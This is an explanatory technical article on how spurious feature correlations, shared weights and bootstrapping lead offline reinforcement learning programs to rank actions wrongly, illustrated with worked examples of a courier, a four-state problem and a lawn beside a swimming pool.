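# Spurious feature correlations in offline reinforcement learning and why they lead to wrong action choices

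## How action values are learned from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on a fixed set of records of past decisions, such as patients' treatment histories and the treatments their physicians chose, or the logged movements of a robot arm. The program tries no actions during training. It uses the records to estimate how well each available action would turn out in each situation, and once in use, it takes the action with the highest estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), discusses uses in health care, dialogue systems and robotics, where trial and error can be expensive or dangerous.

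In most datasets of past decisions, some features of the situation nearly always appear together, and some situations are much more common than others. A program that estimates action values from these features may attribute an outcome to the wrong feature, or apply a value learned in a common situation to a rare one where it does not hold. Its predictions can then match the data closely on average, and so do well on the usual measures of fit, but still rank the actions in the wrong order. This is usually called "spurious correlation", but the term covers at least four different problems, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the program computes its estimates.

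### States, actions and values

A *state* s describes the situation the program faces, an *action* a is something it can do there, and the *reward* r is a number that measures how good the immediate result was. The action leads to a *next state* s′. These four items make up one *transition*, and the *logged data* are the fixed set of recorded transitions. A *policy* is any rule for picking actions, possibly a random one. The *behaviour policy* is the rule, person or system that picked the actions in the logged data, and the *data distribution* μ(s,a) is the fraction of logged transitions that have state s and action a.

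The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, and that the program observes the full state. Often the program observes only part of the state, as when a robot in a maze sees only the wall in front of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, treats partial observation as a separate and much harder problem.

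Since rewards may come late, the model also includes a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, here usually the best one. The *greedy action* in a state is the one with the highest estimated value.

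*Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the discount factor γ with three squares in a column and an exit at each end. The program moves up or down and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the lower exit and 0 otherwise. From the middle square, both moves are worth 0 when γ = 0, because neither gives an immediate reward. Both are worth 1 when γ = 1, because a program that moves up can still turn round and reach the lower exit, so the values don't show which move is better. When γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, because the detour takes two extra moves.

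The best action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the value of a pair to the values one step later:

Q(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state.

### Fitting the values to logged data

*Fitted Q-iteration* turns that equation into a procedure. It starts from an arbitrary estimate, say zero everywhere, and computes a target for each logged transition from the old estimate:

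y = r + γ max Q_old(s′,a′)

Holding the targets fixed, it then chooses the new estimate that minimises the squared loss over the logged data:

L = average of [ y − Q_new(s,a) ]²

Each round starts from the previous round's estimate, and the rounds repeat until the estimates settle. Levine and colleagues reserve the name fitted Q-iteration for methods that complete each minimisation, whereas the original Q-learning takes one small step per transition. Setting the number of newly collected transitions to zero makes either method offline.

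In the column of squares, with γ = 0.9 and every move in the log, the first round assigns a value of 1 to moving down from the bottom square and 0 to every other move. The second round assigns 0.9 to moving down from the middle square, the third assigns 0.81 to moving down from the top square, and the fourth assigns 0.729 to moving up from the middle square. Value spreads backwards one step per round because each target contains the current estimate for the next state. Using an estimate inside a training target is called *bootstrapping*.

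Errors spread the same way. In *A Tutorial*, a survey of offline theory, Che (2025) separates two sources of error in the targets. More data reduces the error from noise in the rewards and transitions, but not the error that arises when the chosen form of estimate cannot represent the targets. The maximum in the target adds another risk because it selects the action with the highest estimate, even if that action rarely appears in the logged data.

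### One entry per pair, or one weight for many

The simplest estimate is a table with one free entry for every state-action pair. Least squares sets each entry to the average target of that pair's own transitions, so other pairs affect it only through the next-state values in those targets. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) restates the known result that Q-learning with a table reaches the best policy if it visits every pair infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. But a table becomes unmanageable when the states are continuous or very numerous, and it provides no information about pairs missing from the log.

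A linear estimate describes each pair by a list of numbers, its *features* φ(s,a), and fits one weight per feature:

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

Fitting now adjusts these shared parameters, whereas a table method would adjust a separate entry for each state-action pair. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws this contrast for fitted Q-learning in general. Each weight affects the estimate for every pair in which its feature is present. This sharing extends the estimate to pairs with few or no records, but it can also carry a value from a pair where it is right to one where it is wrong. Neural networks share parameters too, but the linear case is simple enough to calculate by hand.

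Here is a constructed example. A courier program chooses between a motorway and a side road. In dry weather the motorway is worth 10, in snow only 2. The estimate has a single weight w for "takes the motorway", whatever the weather, so both pairs have the feature value 1 and both get the estimate w. Each trip ends the task and always pays exactly its value, so there is no noise and no bootstrapping. If μ_dry and μ_snow are the two shares of the logged motorway trips, adding up to 1, the loss is

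L(w) = μ_dry (10 − w)² + μ_snow (2 − w)²

and setting its derivative to zero gives

w = 10 μ_dry + 2 μ_snow

Least squares returns the average of the two true values, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

| Share dry | Share snow | Estimate w | Error, dry | Error, snow | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.80 | 7.20 | 0.80 | 5.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
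| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.20 | 0.80 | 7.20 | 5.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.92 | 0.08 | 7.92 | 0.63 |

From the second row down, the fit improves as snow becomes rarer, while the estimate for the motorway in snow gets steadily worse. A log with the same mix of weather but a thousand times longer would give the same w.

When the two pairs have different feature values φ₁ and φ₂, with true values Q₁ and Q₂ and shares μ₁ and μ₂, the solution becomes

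w = (μ₁φ₁Q₁ + μ₂φ₂Q₂) / (μ₁φ₁² + μ₂φ₂²)

Santos and colleagues derive a formula of this form for a four-state example, assuming the exact action values are available as targets. Fitting a single state-action pair would give a weight of Q/φ. The fitted weight for the whole dataset is an average of these ratios, with each ratio counted in proportion to the pair's share of the data times the square of its feature. A pair can therefore dominate the average because it is common or because its feature is large.

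### Order decides the action

Suppose the side road is worth 5 in snow, and the program estimates this correctly using a separate weight. It should take the side road, because the motorway is worth only 2 in snow. But it compares 5 with w, its estimate for the motorway, so it takes the motorway when w exceeds 5. This happens when dry trips make up more than three eighths of the logged motorway trips. Below that share, the program correctly takes the side road, even though its estimate for the motorway in snow can still be much too high, such as 4.9.

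Greedy action selection depends only on the order of the estimated values, so a small error can change the chosen action while a much larger one may not. A table of illustrative values in *Reinforcement Learning* can be used to show this. One row gives two actions the estimates 4.90 and 5.10, and another gives them 5.05 and 4.95. An error that turned the first row into the second would move each estimate by only 0.15 but would change the preferred action. A third row has the estimates 1.00 and 9.00. An error that turned these into 4.90 and 5.10 would move each estimate by 3.90, 26 times as far, and the second action would still be preferred.

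The *action gap* is the difference between the value of the best action and that of the second-best. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the worst case lowers the best action's estimate by ε and raises the second-best's by ε, so their order can change only where the gap is at most 2ε. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this bound to limit the set of states in which errors can alter the greedy action. In the examples above, an error of 0.15 can close a gap of 0.20 because twice the error is 0.30, but an error of 3.90 cannot close a gap of 8 because twice the error is 7.80.

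Adding 100 to every action's estimated value in a state doesn't change which action is chosen. *When Does Action Credit Need Updating?* (2026) therefore works with the difference c between two actions' values and the change Δc that an update makes to it. If |Δc| is smaller than |c|, the ranking of the two actions stays the same. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because direction also matters, and a large change that widens the difference preserves the ranking too.

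*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that the larger the gap between two actions' values, the more a wrong choice loses but the less likely it is. This holds roughly when errors are modest everywhere. A shared weight can break it, because the error it produces in a rare pair depends on the values of other pairs and need not be small where the gap is large. In the last row of the courier table, the error in snow is 7.92 and the true gap is 3, so the program chooses the much worse action every time it snows. Che accordingly describes the task in offline learning as finding out which actions bring higher returns, for which small errors in the values are not enough.

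### Why an offline learner cannot find its mistake

A program that keeps acting while it learns will encounter the error. Suppose the courier program, with 90 dry and 10 snowy motorway trips in its log and therefore w = 9.2, operates through a long spell of snow. It takes the motorway with a predicted reward of 9.2, receives 2, and adds the trip to the log. After 140 such trips, the log holds 90 dry and 150 snowy trips and w has fallen to 5. After one more, the program switches to the side road. Levine and colleagues describe this as how online learning ordinarily deals with over-optimistic values: the policy tries actions that look good, and the resulting rewards show that they are not.

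Finding the mistake does not fix it, because new dry trips can push w up again when the dry weather returns. Santos and colleagues observed similar swings in their four-state example when they let a program with shared features collect its own data. To fix the mistake permanently, the courier needs a feature that separates snow from dry weather.

The offline learner cannot take a trip and correct its estimate from a disappointing result. Its log contains ten trips that contradict the estimate, but the fit already accounts for them and the other ninety outweigh them, so more training on the same log changes nothing. If the log had contained no snowy motorway trips, it would have held no evidence against the estimate. Levine and colleagues describe the general difficulty as one of answering "what if" questions, because the new policy has to act differently from the behaviour policy to do better,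 and the data provide the least information about those different actions.

A theorem from earlier work on imitation learning shows how a lack of feedback can lead to more mistakes. Even if every logged state is labeled with the correct action, the best guaranteed limit on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, because one mistake can lead the learner into states unlike any in the log. If the learner can visit those states and obtain correct actions there, the limit grows only in proportion to the length. Feedback also appears to help in practice. In 2018, a robot-grasping system called QT-Opt learned effective grasps from about 500,000 logged attempts, and further practice on the robot still improved it considerably. However, the practice also added data, so the result does not isolate the benefit of correcting one's own errors.

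### Four meanings of "spurious correlation"

The courier's mistake came from one weight doing duty for two pairs. The same phrase also turns up for problems with other origins.

- Pairs that share a weight: the estimate has one number for two pairs with different values, and the commoner pair largely determines it. A restaurant chain has a single star rating for all its branches, most of the reviews come from the excellent one in town, and a traveller trusts the rating at the airport.
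- State features that occur together: the reward depends on one feature, but another nearly always accompanies it, and the fit puts weight on the companion. Someone who has always found warm bread when there was a queue at the bakery joins a queue at closing time and comes home with the morning's loaves.
- Actions that did well by chance: an action with few records gets too high an estimate because its few outcomes happened to be good. A driver tries a back road once, meets nothing but green lights, and takes it for the fastest way home ever after.
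- A hidden cause: a variable that nobody recorded influenced both the logged action and the reward. Large fires bring more fire engines and also do more damage, so a log without the size of the fire makes it look harmful to send engines.

More records of the same kind would reliably fix only the error about the lucky back road. Che notes that such overestimates arise for state-action pairs with few records, which is the reason for pessimism, the practice of lowering estimates where the data give little support. The restaurant rating needs separate scores, or at least a different balance of reviews. The bakery example needs records of a queue without fresh bread or fresh bread without a queue, and a log may hold very few of these. The fire log needs to include the size of each fire, or some cases where engines were sent regardless of size. A table with a separate entry for every state-action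 pair would have prevented the courier's error, but not the fire brigade's.

A *spurious feature* predicts value in the logged data only because it occurs together with a *causal feature*, which itself affects the reward or the next state. Only the bakery queue fits this definition. Che's "spurious data" has a different meaning and refers to transitions from situations that the program could never reach by acting, such as a cleaning robot being on a shelf where somebody has placed it.

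## A four-state example in which shared features reverse the correct actions

In the courier example, the program went wrong only in snow. But when one state leads to another, an error that a shared weight causes in the later state can also change the action in the earlier one. Santos and colleagues designed a four-state problem, small enough to solve by hand, to show how the data distribution affects Q-learning. With the same rewards and features, the program either earns 100.3 on average or loses 45, depending on the mix of records in the log.

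### Rewards, features and true values

The task starts in state s₁. The program chooses between two actions, a₁ and a₂, in s₁ and s₂, and the other two states end the task. In s₁, a₁ gives a reward of 100 and ends the task with probability 0.99, but leads to s₂ with probability 0.01. Action a₂ gives a reward of −10 and always leads to s₂. In s₂, a₁ gives a reward of −35 and a₂ gives a reward of 30, and both end the task. There is no discounting (γ = 1), so each action's true value is its reward plus the value of the best continuation.

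| State and action | Reward | What follows | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁ | 100 | end (0.99) or s₂ (0.01) | 100 + 0.01 × 30 = 100.3 | w₁ |
| s₁, a₂ | −10 | s₂ | −10 + 30 = 20 | w₂ |
| s₂, a₁ | −35 | end | −35 | αw₁ |
| s₂, a₂ | 30 | end | 30 | w₃ |

The best policy takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂.

The linear estimate has three weights for these four state-action pairs. Action a₂ has a separate weight in each state, but a₁ uses the same weight w₁ in both, with feature value 1 in s₁ and a fixed α > 0 in s₂. The estimates for a₁ are therefore w₁ in s₁ and αw₁ in s₂. No w₁ can fit both true values, 100.3 and −35, because they have opposite signs and α is positive.

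Correct actions require much less than correct values. Suppose w₂ and w₃ have their true values, 20 and 30. The program then takes a₁ in s₁ if w₁ is above 20, and a₂ in s₂ if αw₁ is below 30. Both actions are correct when

20 < w₁ < 30/α

Such a w₁ exists only if 30/α is greater than 20, so α must be below 3/2. For α = 1.25, the value used from here on, w₁ must lie between 20 and 24. A weight of 22 gives estimates of 22 and 27.5 for the two pairs, which are wrong by 78.3 and 62.5, but the program still always chooses the correct action. Least squares, however, minimises the errors in the values, so it gives a weight between 20 and 24 only if the data happen to make such a weight the best fit.

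### How the mix of records sets the weight

The pairs (s₁,a₁) and (s₂,a₁) share w₁. Let p be the fraction of their logged transitions that come from (s₁,a₁). With 600 transitions from (s₁,a₁) and 400 from (s₂,a₁), p = 0.6. The number of a₂ transitions doesn't matter, as long as each state has some, because w₂ and w₃ each apply to only one pair.

Write M for the larger of the two estimates in s₂, αw₁ and 30. The training target for (s₁,a₁) is 100 + 0.01M on average, and the target for (s₂,a₁) is −35. Apart from a constant due to the random transition, the loss on the two pairs is

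L(w₁) = p (100 + 0.01M − w₁)² + (1 − p)(−35 − αw₁)²

Fitted Q-iteration holds M fixed during each round. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w₁ = [ p (100 + 0.01M) − 35α(1 − p) ] / [ p + α²(1 − p) ]

The rounds then repeat until w₁ and M agree. At p = 0.5, for instance, M = 30 gives w₁ = (50.15 − 21.875) / (0.5 + 0.78125) = 22.1. Since 1.25 × 22.1 = 27.6 is less than 30, M was indeed 30 and the solution stands. If αw₁ comes out above 30, M equals αw₁, and solving for w₁ again gives

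w₁ = [ 100p − 35α(1 − p) ] / [ p + α²(1 − p) − 0.01αp ]

The table gives the results for five mixes. The return is what the greedy policy really earns on average from s₁.

| p | w₁ = estimate of (s₁,a₁) | Estimate of (s₁,a₂) | Estimate of (s₂,a₁) | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Return | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10.4 | 20.0 | 13.0 | a₂, wrong | a₂, right | 20 | 4,615 |
| 0.50 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 27.6 | a₁, right | a₂, right | 100.3 | 5,019 |
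| 0.60 | 34.9 | 33.6 | 43.6 | a₁, right | a₁, wrong | 99.65 | 5,050 |
| 0.70 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 61.3 | a₂, wrong | a₁, wrong | −45 | 4,644 |
| 0.99 | 99.2 | 114.0 | 124.0 | a₂, wrong | a₁, wrong | −45 | 257 |

The policy changes at three values of p. At about 0.48, w₁ passes 20 and the action in s₁ becomes correct. At about 0.52, w₁ passes 24 and the action in s₂ becomes wrong. This lowers the average return by only 0.65, because a policy that takes a₁ in s₁ rarely reaches s₂. At about 0.64, the action in s₁ becomes wrong again, and the return drops from 99.65 to −45. Santos and colleagues give the same first two thresholds but report the third as 0.65, while the formula gives 0.637. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

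As in the courier example, the training loss does not indicate whether the actions are correct. It is lower at p = 0.7, where both actions are wrong, than at p = 0.5, where both are right. At p = 0.99 it is a twentieth of its value at p = 0.5. Someone who picked the value function with the lowest training loss would therefore get one whose actions lose 45 every time.

An equal number of records for each pair does not guarantee correct actions either. It gives p = 0.5, which is within the narrow range where both actions are correct if α = 1.25. But the range is 0.41 to 0.48 if α = 1 and 0.523 to 0.536 if α = 1.4, so equal numbers give a wrong action in both cases. If α is 3/2 or more, the range is empty, and no mix of records in the log makes both actions correct.

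### How the error in s₂ reaches s₁

The estimate for a₂ in s₁ has its own weight, and the log contains all the transitions needed to learn the action's true value of 20. Yet at p = 0.7 the estimate is 51.3. The excess comes entirely from bootstrapping, as can be seen by running fitted Q-iteration from zero and following the estimate round by round.

In the first round, every next-state estimate is zero, and the fit gives w₁ = 48.7, w₂ = −10 and w₃ = 30. The program would correctly take a₁ in s₁. It would also take a₁ in s₂, which is wrong, because the estimate for a₁ there is 1.25 × 48.7 = 60.8 and the estimate for the other action is 30. In the second round, the target for a₂ in s₁ is its reward of −10 plus the larger estimate in s₂, which is 60.8 when it should be 30. This raises w₂ to 50.8, while w₁ rises only to 49.0, so the program would now take a₂ in s₁. Further rounds bring w₂ to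 51.3 and leave w₁ at 49.0.

With exact action values as targets, w₁ would be 48.8 and w₂ would be 20. The program would still choose the wrong action in s₂, but it would take a₁ in s₁ and earn 99.65. The shared weight by itself therefore causes only the error in s₂, which reduces the return only slightly. Bootstrapping increases the loss to 145 by making the route to s₂ look attractive.

A table removes both errors. Its entries converge to 100.3, 20, −35 and 30 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, assuming both pairs with a₂ also appear in the log. At p = 0 or p = 1, one of the pairs that shared a weight has no records, so its entry keeps its initial value. Chance variation in the log can't reverse the order of the actions either. Even if a short log greatly overrepresented the rare transition to s₂, the entry for a₁ in s₁ would stay between 100 and 130, well above 20. Giving a₁ in s₂ its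 own weight has the same effect as using a table.

### Wrong values that settle, and values that diverge

Older examples of trouble with shared features show a different failure, in which the weights grow without limit. In the best known, published by Leemon Baird in 1995, this happens to Q-learning for some data distributions, even though all rewards are zero and the features can represent the true values exactly. To see why, suppose a state with feature value 1 always leads to a state with feature value 2, every reward is zero, and the log contains only this transition. If the current weight is w, the target is γ × 2w, so each round multiplies the weight by 2γ. With γ = 0.9, a starting weight of 1 becomes 1.8, then 3.24, then 5.83, although the correct weight is 0.

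In the four-state problem, the estimates converge quickly. At p = 0.7, each round reduces the remaining error in w₁ by more than 99%. The estimates and the loss would both look stable during training. *A new convergent variant of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos, 2020) proves that a two-speed version of linear Q-learning converges under certain conditions. Convergence alone would not correct the reversed actions in the four-state problem, because the ordinary procedure already converges there.

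Zico Kolter's 2011 example is closer, since it also concerns the quality of the solution. It shows that bootstrapping can have a solution arbitrarily far from the true values even when the features allow a close fit. With the features of Santos and colleagues, a close fit is impossible. A correct policy is possible for any α below 3/2, but least squares fails to find it for most data distributions.

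### What happens when the program collects the log

Only a narrow range of p produces correct actions, so it matters which logs would fall inside it. In an example constructed to check this, a program begins each task in s₁ and takes its greedy action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time.

Suppose the behaviour policy's greedy actions are both correct. In 1,000 tasks, it takes a₁ in s₁ about 950 times. It reaches s₂ about 60 times and takes a₁ there only 3 times, which gives p = 0.997. A learner trained on this log gets both actions wrong. A better behaviour policy takes the bad action in s₂ less often, so the log has fewer records of it to offset the many good outcomes of a₁ in s₁.

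In 1,000 tasks, completely random choices produce 500 transitions of (s₁,a₁) and about 252 of (s₂,a₁), so p = 0.66 and both actions again come out wrong. Each action occurs often in each state, but the counts differ because the program starts every task in s₁ and reaches s₂ in only half of them. In larger experiments, Santos and colleagues found that varied data suit offline learning well, but random behaviour does not guarantee evenly spread data.

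The calculation also explains the swings that Santos and colleagues observed when they let a program learn from its own experience. Such a program draws its training data from a store of past transitions called a *replay buffer*. If the buffer is small, new transitions soon replace the old ones. In the extreme case, the program trains only on records of its latest policy. The correct policy then gives p = 0.997, and training on its records makes both actions wrong. The resulting policy leads to s₂ in most tasks and takes a₁ there, which gives p = 0.05. Training on those records corrects the action in s₂ but leaves a₂ as the choice in s₁. That policy gives p = 0.513, which is just inside the range where training produces the correct policy, so the cycle starts again.

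Keeping every record in the buffer removes the cycle but not the error. Above p = 0.637, the program avoids a₁ in s₁ and new records lower p, while just below it, the program takes a₁ in s₁ and new records raise p. So p stays near 0.637, and more experience doesn't move it back to between 0.48 and 0.52. Near 0.637, the return jumps between 99.65 and −45, and the action in s₂ is always wrong.

### Would a larger model remove the problem?

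Because Santos and colleagues chose the rewards and features to bring out the effect, their problem can't show how often it occurs in practice. One objection is that three weights cannot represent four unrelated values, and adding a fourth would remove the error. Modern value functions are neural networks with far more parameters than transitions to fit, so they may not have to give two pairs with different values the same estimate.

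In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained pairs of neural networks with the same architecture but different starting weights on 57 Atari video games. The active network learned from its own play. The passive network trained on the same batches of transitions in the same order, but did not influence which transitions they contained. The active networks learned to play, but the passive ones generally did not.

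Since the two networks had the same architecture, the passive network was large enough to represent a good policy. Its estimates were similar to the active network's for the actions that the active network usually took, but less similar for other actions. After 100 million steps of training, the greedy actions of the two networks differed in more than 75% of the states on average. Some of these differences will have been harmless, because the choice of action hardly matters at many moments in a video game, but the passive networks' low scores show that other differences hurt performance.

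Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether bootstrapping caused the failure by training the passive network on the active network's targets. The passive network stopped overestimating values relative to the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. It also failed when the researchers removed bootstrapping and trained the network on the recorded returns instead. The errors therefore occurred even without bootstrapping, although bootstrapping amplified them, as it does in the four-state problem.

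In another version of the experiment, the researchers made two copies of a trained network, froze one to generate data, and continued to train the other on those data. The second copy started with a good policy and learned from data generated by that same policy, but its play still deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. In the original set-up, more updates per step made the passive network worse, so training it for longer could not have been the remedy.

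The results on network size partly support the objection. In small control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, Ostrovski and colleagues varied the networks from 4 to 512 units per layer and from no hidden layers to two. Wider networks reduced the gap between active and passive performance, as one would expect if a shortage of parameters forces different pairs to share estimates. Deeper networks increased the gap. The researchers speculate that depth favours simpler solutions, which apply the same value too widely.

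These experiments provide only limited evidence about shared features. In the four-state problem, the error remains however many records each pair has. In the Atari games, the actions that the passive network misjudged mostly had few records, so the effects of scarce data and shared features were mixed. Ostrovski and colleagues did not directly measure how much a value learned for one pair affected another. Their best indirect evidence comes from a test in which the passive network took all but its last layer from the active network and trained only the linear output layer. It performed as well as the active network. Passive data was evidently good enough for fitting the linear layer when the features were good, which suggests that the trouble came from learning the features.

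### How bootstrapping makes features alike

The last layer of a value network computes a linear estimate from features φ that are also learned during training. In the four-state problem, the two feature lists for a₁, (1, 0, 0) and (α, 0, 0), have dot product α. When this dot product is large, changing the weights to raise the estimate for one state-action pair also raises it considerably for the other. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found in *DR3* that bootstrapping can increase such dot products during training even though nothing in the loss rewards an increase.

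Kumar and colleagues trained value networks on 1% of the transitions recorded while another program learned two Atari games. One network fitted the recorded returns directly, without bootstrapping. Another bootstrapped from the action actually recorded at the next step (offline SARSA). In both, the dot products between the features of successive state-action pairs soon levelled off at low values. A third network bootstrapped from an action taken from a model of the behaviour policy, and a fourth from the action with the highest estimated value, as Q-learning does. In these two, the dot products kept growing, even while the average estimated value stayed roughly constant for long stretches. Kumar and colleagues call this growth *feature co-adaptation*.

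The comparison with offline SARSA narrows down the cause. Offline SARSA and the third network both bootstrapped and both estimated the value of the behaviour policy, but only offline SARSA always took the next state-action pair in its target from the log. Using next actions that were plausible but absent from the log was enough to make the features more alike.

Kumar and colleagues explain this through the choice that a large network leaves open. With more parameters than transitions, many settings of the parameters fit all the training targets perfectly. Random variation in the training steps makes some of these settings stable and others unstable. Under simplifying assumptions about that variation, the stable settings are those that keep the following sum low:

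R = sum of [ ‖∇Q(s,a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s,a)·∇Q(s′,a′) ]

Here ∇Q(s,a) lists how strongly each parameter affects the estimate for the pair (s,a). Ordinary regression has only the first term, which favours small gradients and is generally thought to help networks generalise. Bootstrapping adds the second term, whose minus sign makes R fall as the gradients of successive pairs become more alike. A next pair that also occurs as a record has its own squared term, which limits the growth of its gradient, but nothing in R penalises a large gradient for a pair that occurs only in the targets.

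This answers the objection about size more definitely. The extra parameters let the network fit every logged transition, which three weights could not do in the four-state problem, but they do not determine the values of state-action pairs that appear only inside targets. Bootstrapping tends to tie those values to the values of the preceding pairs. R is constant in the linear case, so this mechanism plays no part in the four-state problem, where α was fixed from the start. Estimates depend on each other in both cases, but training creates that dependence only in the network.

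It is harder to establish how much harm the dependence does. Kumar and colleagues took a well-trained network with low dot products and trained it further on the log with each of two algorithms. One was DQN, the standard neural-network form of Q-learning, and the other was CQL, which penalises high estimates for actions missing from the data. The dot products rose and the policies got worse, while the training loss remained generally small. The small loss rules out a failure to fit the data, and the CQL result makes ordinary overestimation of missing actions an unlikely explanation. But something else could have caused both the rise in dot products and the decline in the policies.

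They also proved that linear learning does not converge if the features of successive pairs are too similar, specifically if

sum of φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′) ≥ (1/γ) × sum of φ(s,a)·φ(s,a)

In the small example with feature values 1 and 2, this condition becomes 2 ≥ 1/γ, so the weight fails to converge when γ is at least one half. In the four-state problem at p = 0.7, the condition is far from met, since its left side is below 0.01 and its right side is above 1.16. Both actions are still wrong, so a check for this kind of divergence would miss the error.

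A stronger test is to intervene on the features. DR3 adds the feature dot products of successive pairs, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss to keep them low. It improved existing offline methods by about 60% on the harder tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On 17 Atari games, it improved stability over long training by 25% for CQL and by 160% for REM, a method that combines many value estimates. It also prevented most of the deterioration from a good starting point. These gains make it likely that co-adaptation causes some of the damage, although the penalty also limits the size of the features, which could help for other reasons.

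### What later work adds

Strongly related features also appear in newer algorithms. *Offline-to-online Reinforcement Learning for Image-based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations* (2024) proposes *Simplified Q*, which includes a penalty that separates the features of different state-action pairs in a robot's value network. The researchers compared 512 randomly chosen pairs and found much larger dot products between features in two established methods, SAC and CrossQ, than in their own. Because the pairs were not successive, the finding is broader than co-adaptation as Kumar and colleagues defined it. The finding doesn't show by itself that the similar features reversed any actions.

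Errors that spread from state to state are a serious obstacle on long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) measures how far a bootstrapped network's predictions are from its training targets and how far they are from the true action values. The error relative to the true values builds up over the length of the task, and the paper identifies this as a likely reason why offline methods improved so little with more data and larger models. It acknowledges that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still reach the best policy.

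One response is to add up several recorded rewards before bootstrapping, so that an error passes through fewer targets. In the four-state problem, this would help only with some logs. After a₂ in s₁, a two-step target uses the reward recorded in s₂, which is 30 if the behaviour policy took a₂ there but −35 if it took a₁. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) analyses this problem more generally and finds that each poor action a target spans adds a systematic error. In a test task called the combination lock, one-step bootstrapping accumulated error as the task grew longer, while targets spanning several steps failed when the data contained bad actions.

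A theorem in *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) answers the objection about size most directly. It concerns an infinitely wide network that learns from a supplied list of action values, without bootstrapping, and must then act in situations it has not seen. The listed values are too low by varying amounts, but the best action still has the highest value in every training situation. For certain problems, the network is still guaranteed to act suboptimally in the new situations, because the errors in the list follow a pattern that the true values don't have, and the network extends that pattern.

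In the same setting, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that much larger errors can be harmless. If situations that are equivalent under the problem's symmetry receive equal values, and the best action's value is far enough above the others, then with high probability the network acts optimally however low the values are. They tested both results with finite networks on a simulated arm that must reach a central point from different positions around a circle. Networks trained on values that differed between equivalent positions never did better in new positions than networks trained on equal values, and they did worse as the errors grew.

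## Two features that agree in the data and disagree in use

In the four-state problem, three weights could not fit four unrelated values. But a linear estimate can also choose wrong actions when some set of weights gives every true value exactly. This happens when two features always agree in the log. Many sets of weights then fit the log perfectly but give different estimates for the *disagreement states*, in which the two features point to different actions.

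### A lawn beside a swimming pool

In this constructed example, a program decides each afternoon whether to water a lawn beside a public swimming pool. Let x be +1 if the grass is dry and −1 if it is soaked, and let z be +1 if the pool is crowded and −1 if it is empty. Action 1 waters the lawn and has reward x, because water helps dry grass and harms soaked grass. Action 0 does nothing and has reward 0. Each decision ends the task, so there is no bootstrapping, and the rewards contain no noise. Here x is the causal feature, and z is spurious because the crowd has no effect on the grass.

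During logging, hot weather dried the grass and filled the pool with people, and rain did the opposite, so z always equals x in the log. The two logged states are equally common, and the behaviour policy tried both actions in each. The log omits the weather, but unlike the missing fire size in the fire brigade's log, this omission does not bias the rewards, because the reward depends only on the action and x, which are both logged.

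The learner sees x and kz, where k is a positive number that sets the scale of the second feature. Its estimate for watering is

Q(s,1) = w₁x + w₂kz

Action 0 has its own two weights. All its targets are 0, so weights that start at zero stay there, and the program waters whenever Q(s,1) is above 0. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would give the true value of watering in all four possible states. But since z equals x throughout the log, the estimate for every logged state is (w₁ + kw₂)x, and the fit is perfect whenever

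w₁ + kw₂ = 1

For k = 2, the weights (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4) all have a loss of zero. The first pair gives the pool zero weight, and the second gives the grass zero weight.

### Which perfect fit gradient descent finds

*Gradient descent* changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss on the watering records is (1 − w₁ − kw₂)². Writing e for the remaining error 1 − w₁ − kw₂ and η for the step size, one step adds 2ηe to w₁ and 2ηke to w₂. The second weight therefore always grows k times as fast as the first. If both start at zero, they keep the ratio 1 : k, and only one perfect fit has that ratio:

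(w₁, w₂) = (1, k) / (1 + k²)

With k = 2 and η = 0.05, the weights become (0.1, 0.2), then (0.15, 0.3), then (0.175, 0.35), and approach (0.2, 0.4). The error halves at each step.

This is the *minimum-norm* solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For k = 2 that sum is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the weights that use only the pool and 1 for the correct weights. A larger feature can produce the same output with a smaller weight, so minimising the sum of squared weights gives the larger feature more weight. In a logged state with dry grass, the estimate of 1 is made up of 0.2 from the grass and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from the pool.

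Now suppose the pool closes for repairs during a heatwave, so that x = +1 and z = −1. The estimate for watering becomes

Q(s,1) = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

which is −0.6 for k = 2, although the true value is +1. The program leaves the dry lawn without water.

| Grass | Pool | In the log? | True value of watering | Estimate, k = 2 | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | crowded | yes | 1 | 1 | water | 1 |
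| soaked | empty | yes | −1 | −1 | do nothing | 0 |
| dry | empty | no | 1 | −0.6 | do nothing | 0 |
| soaked | crowded | no | −1 | 0.6 | water | −1 |

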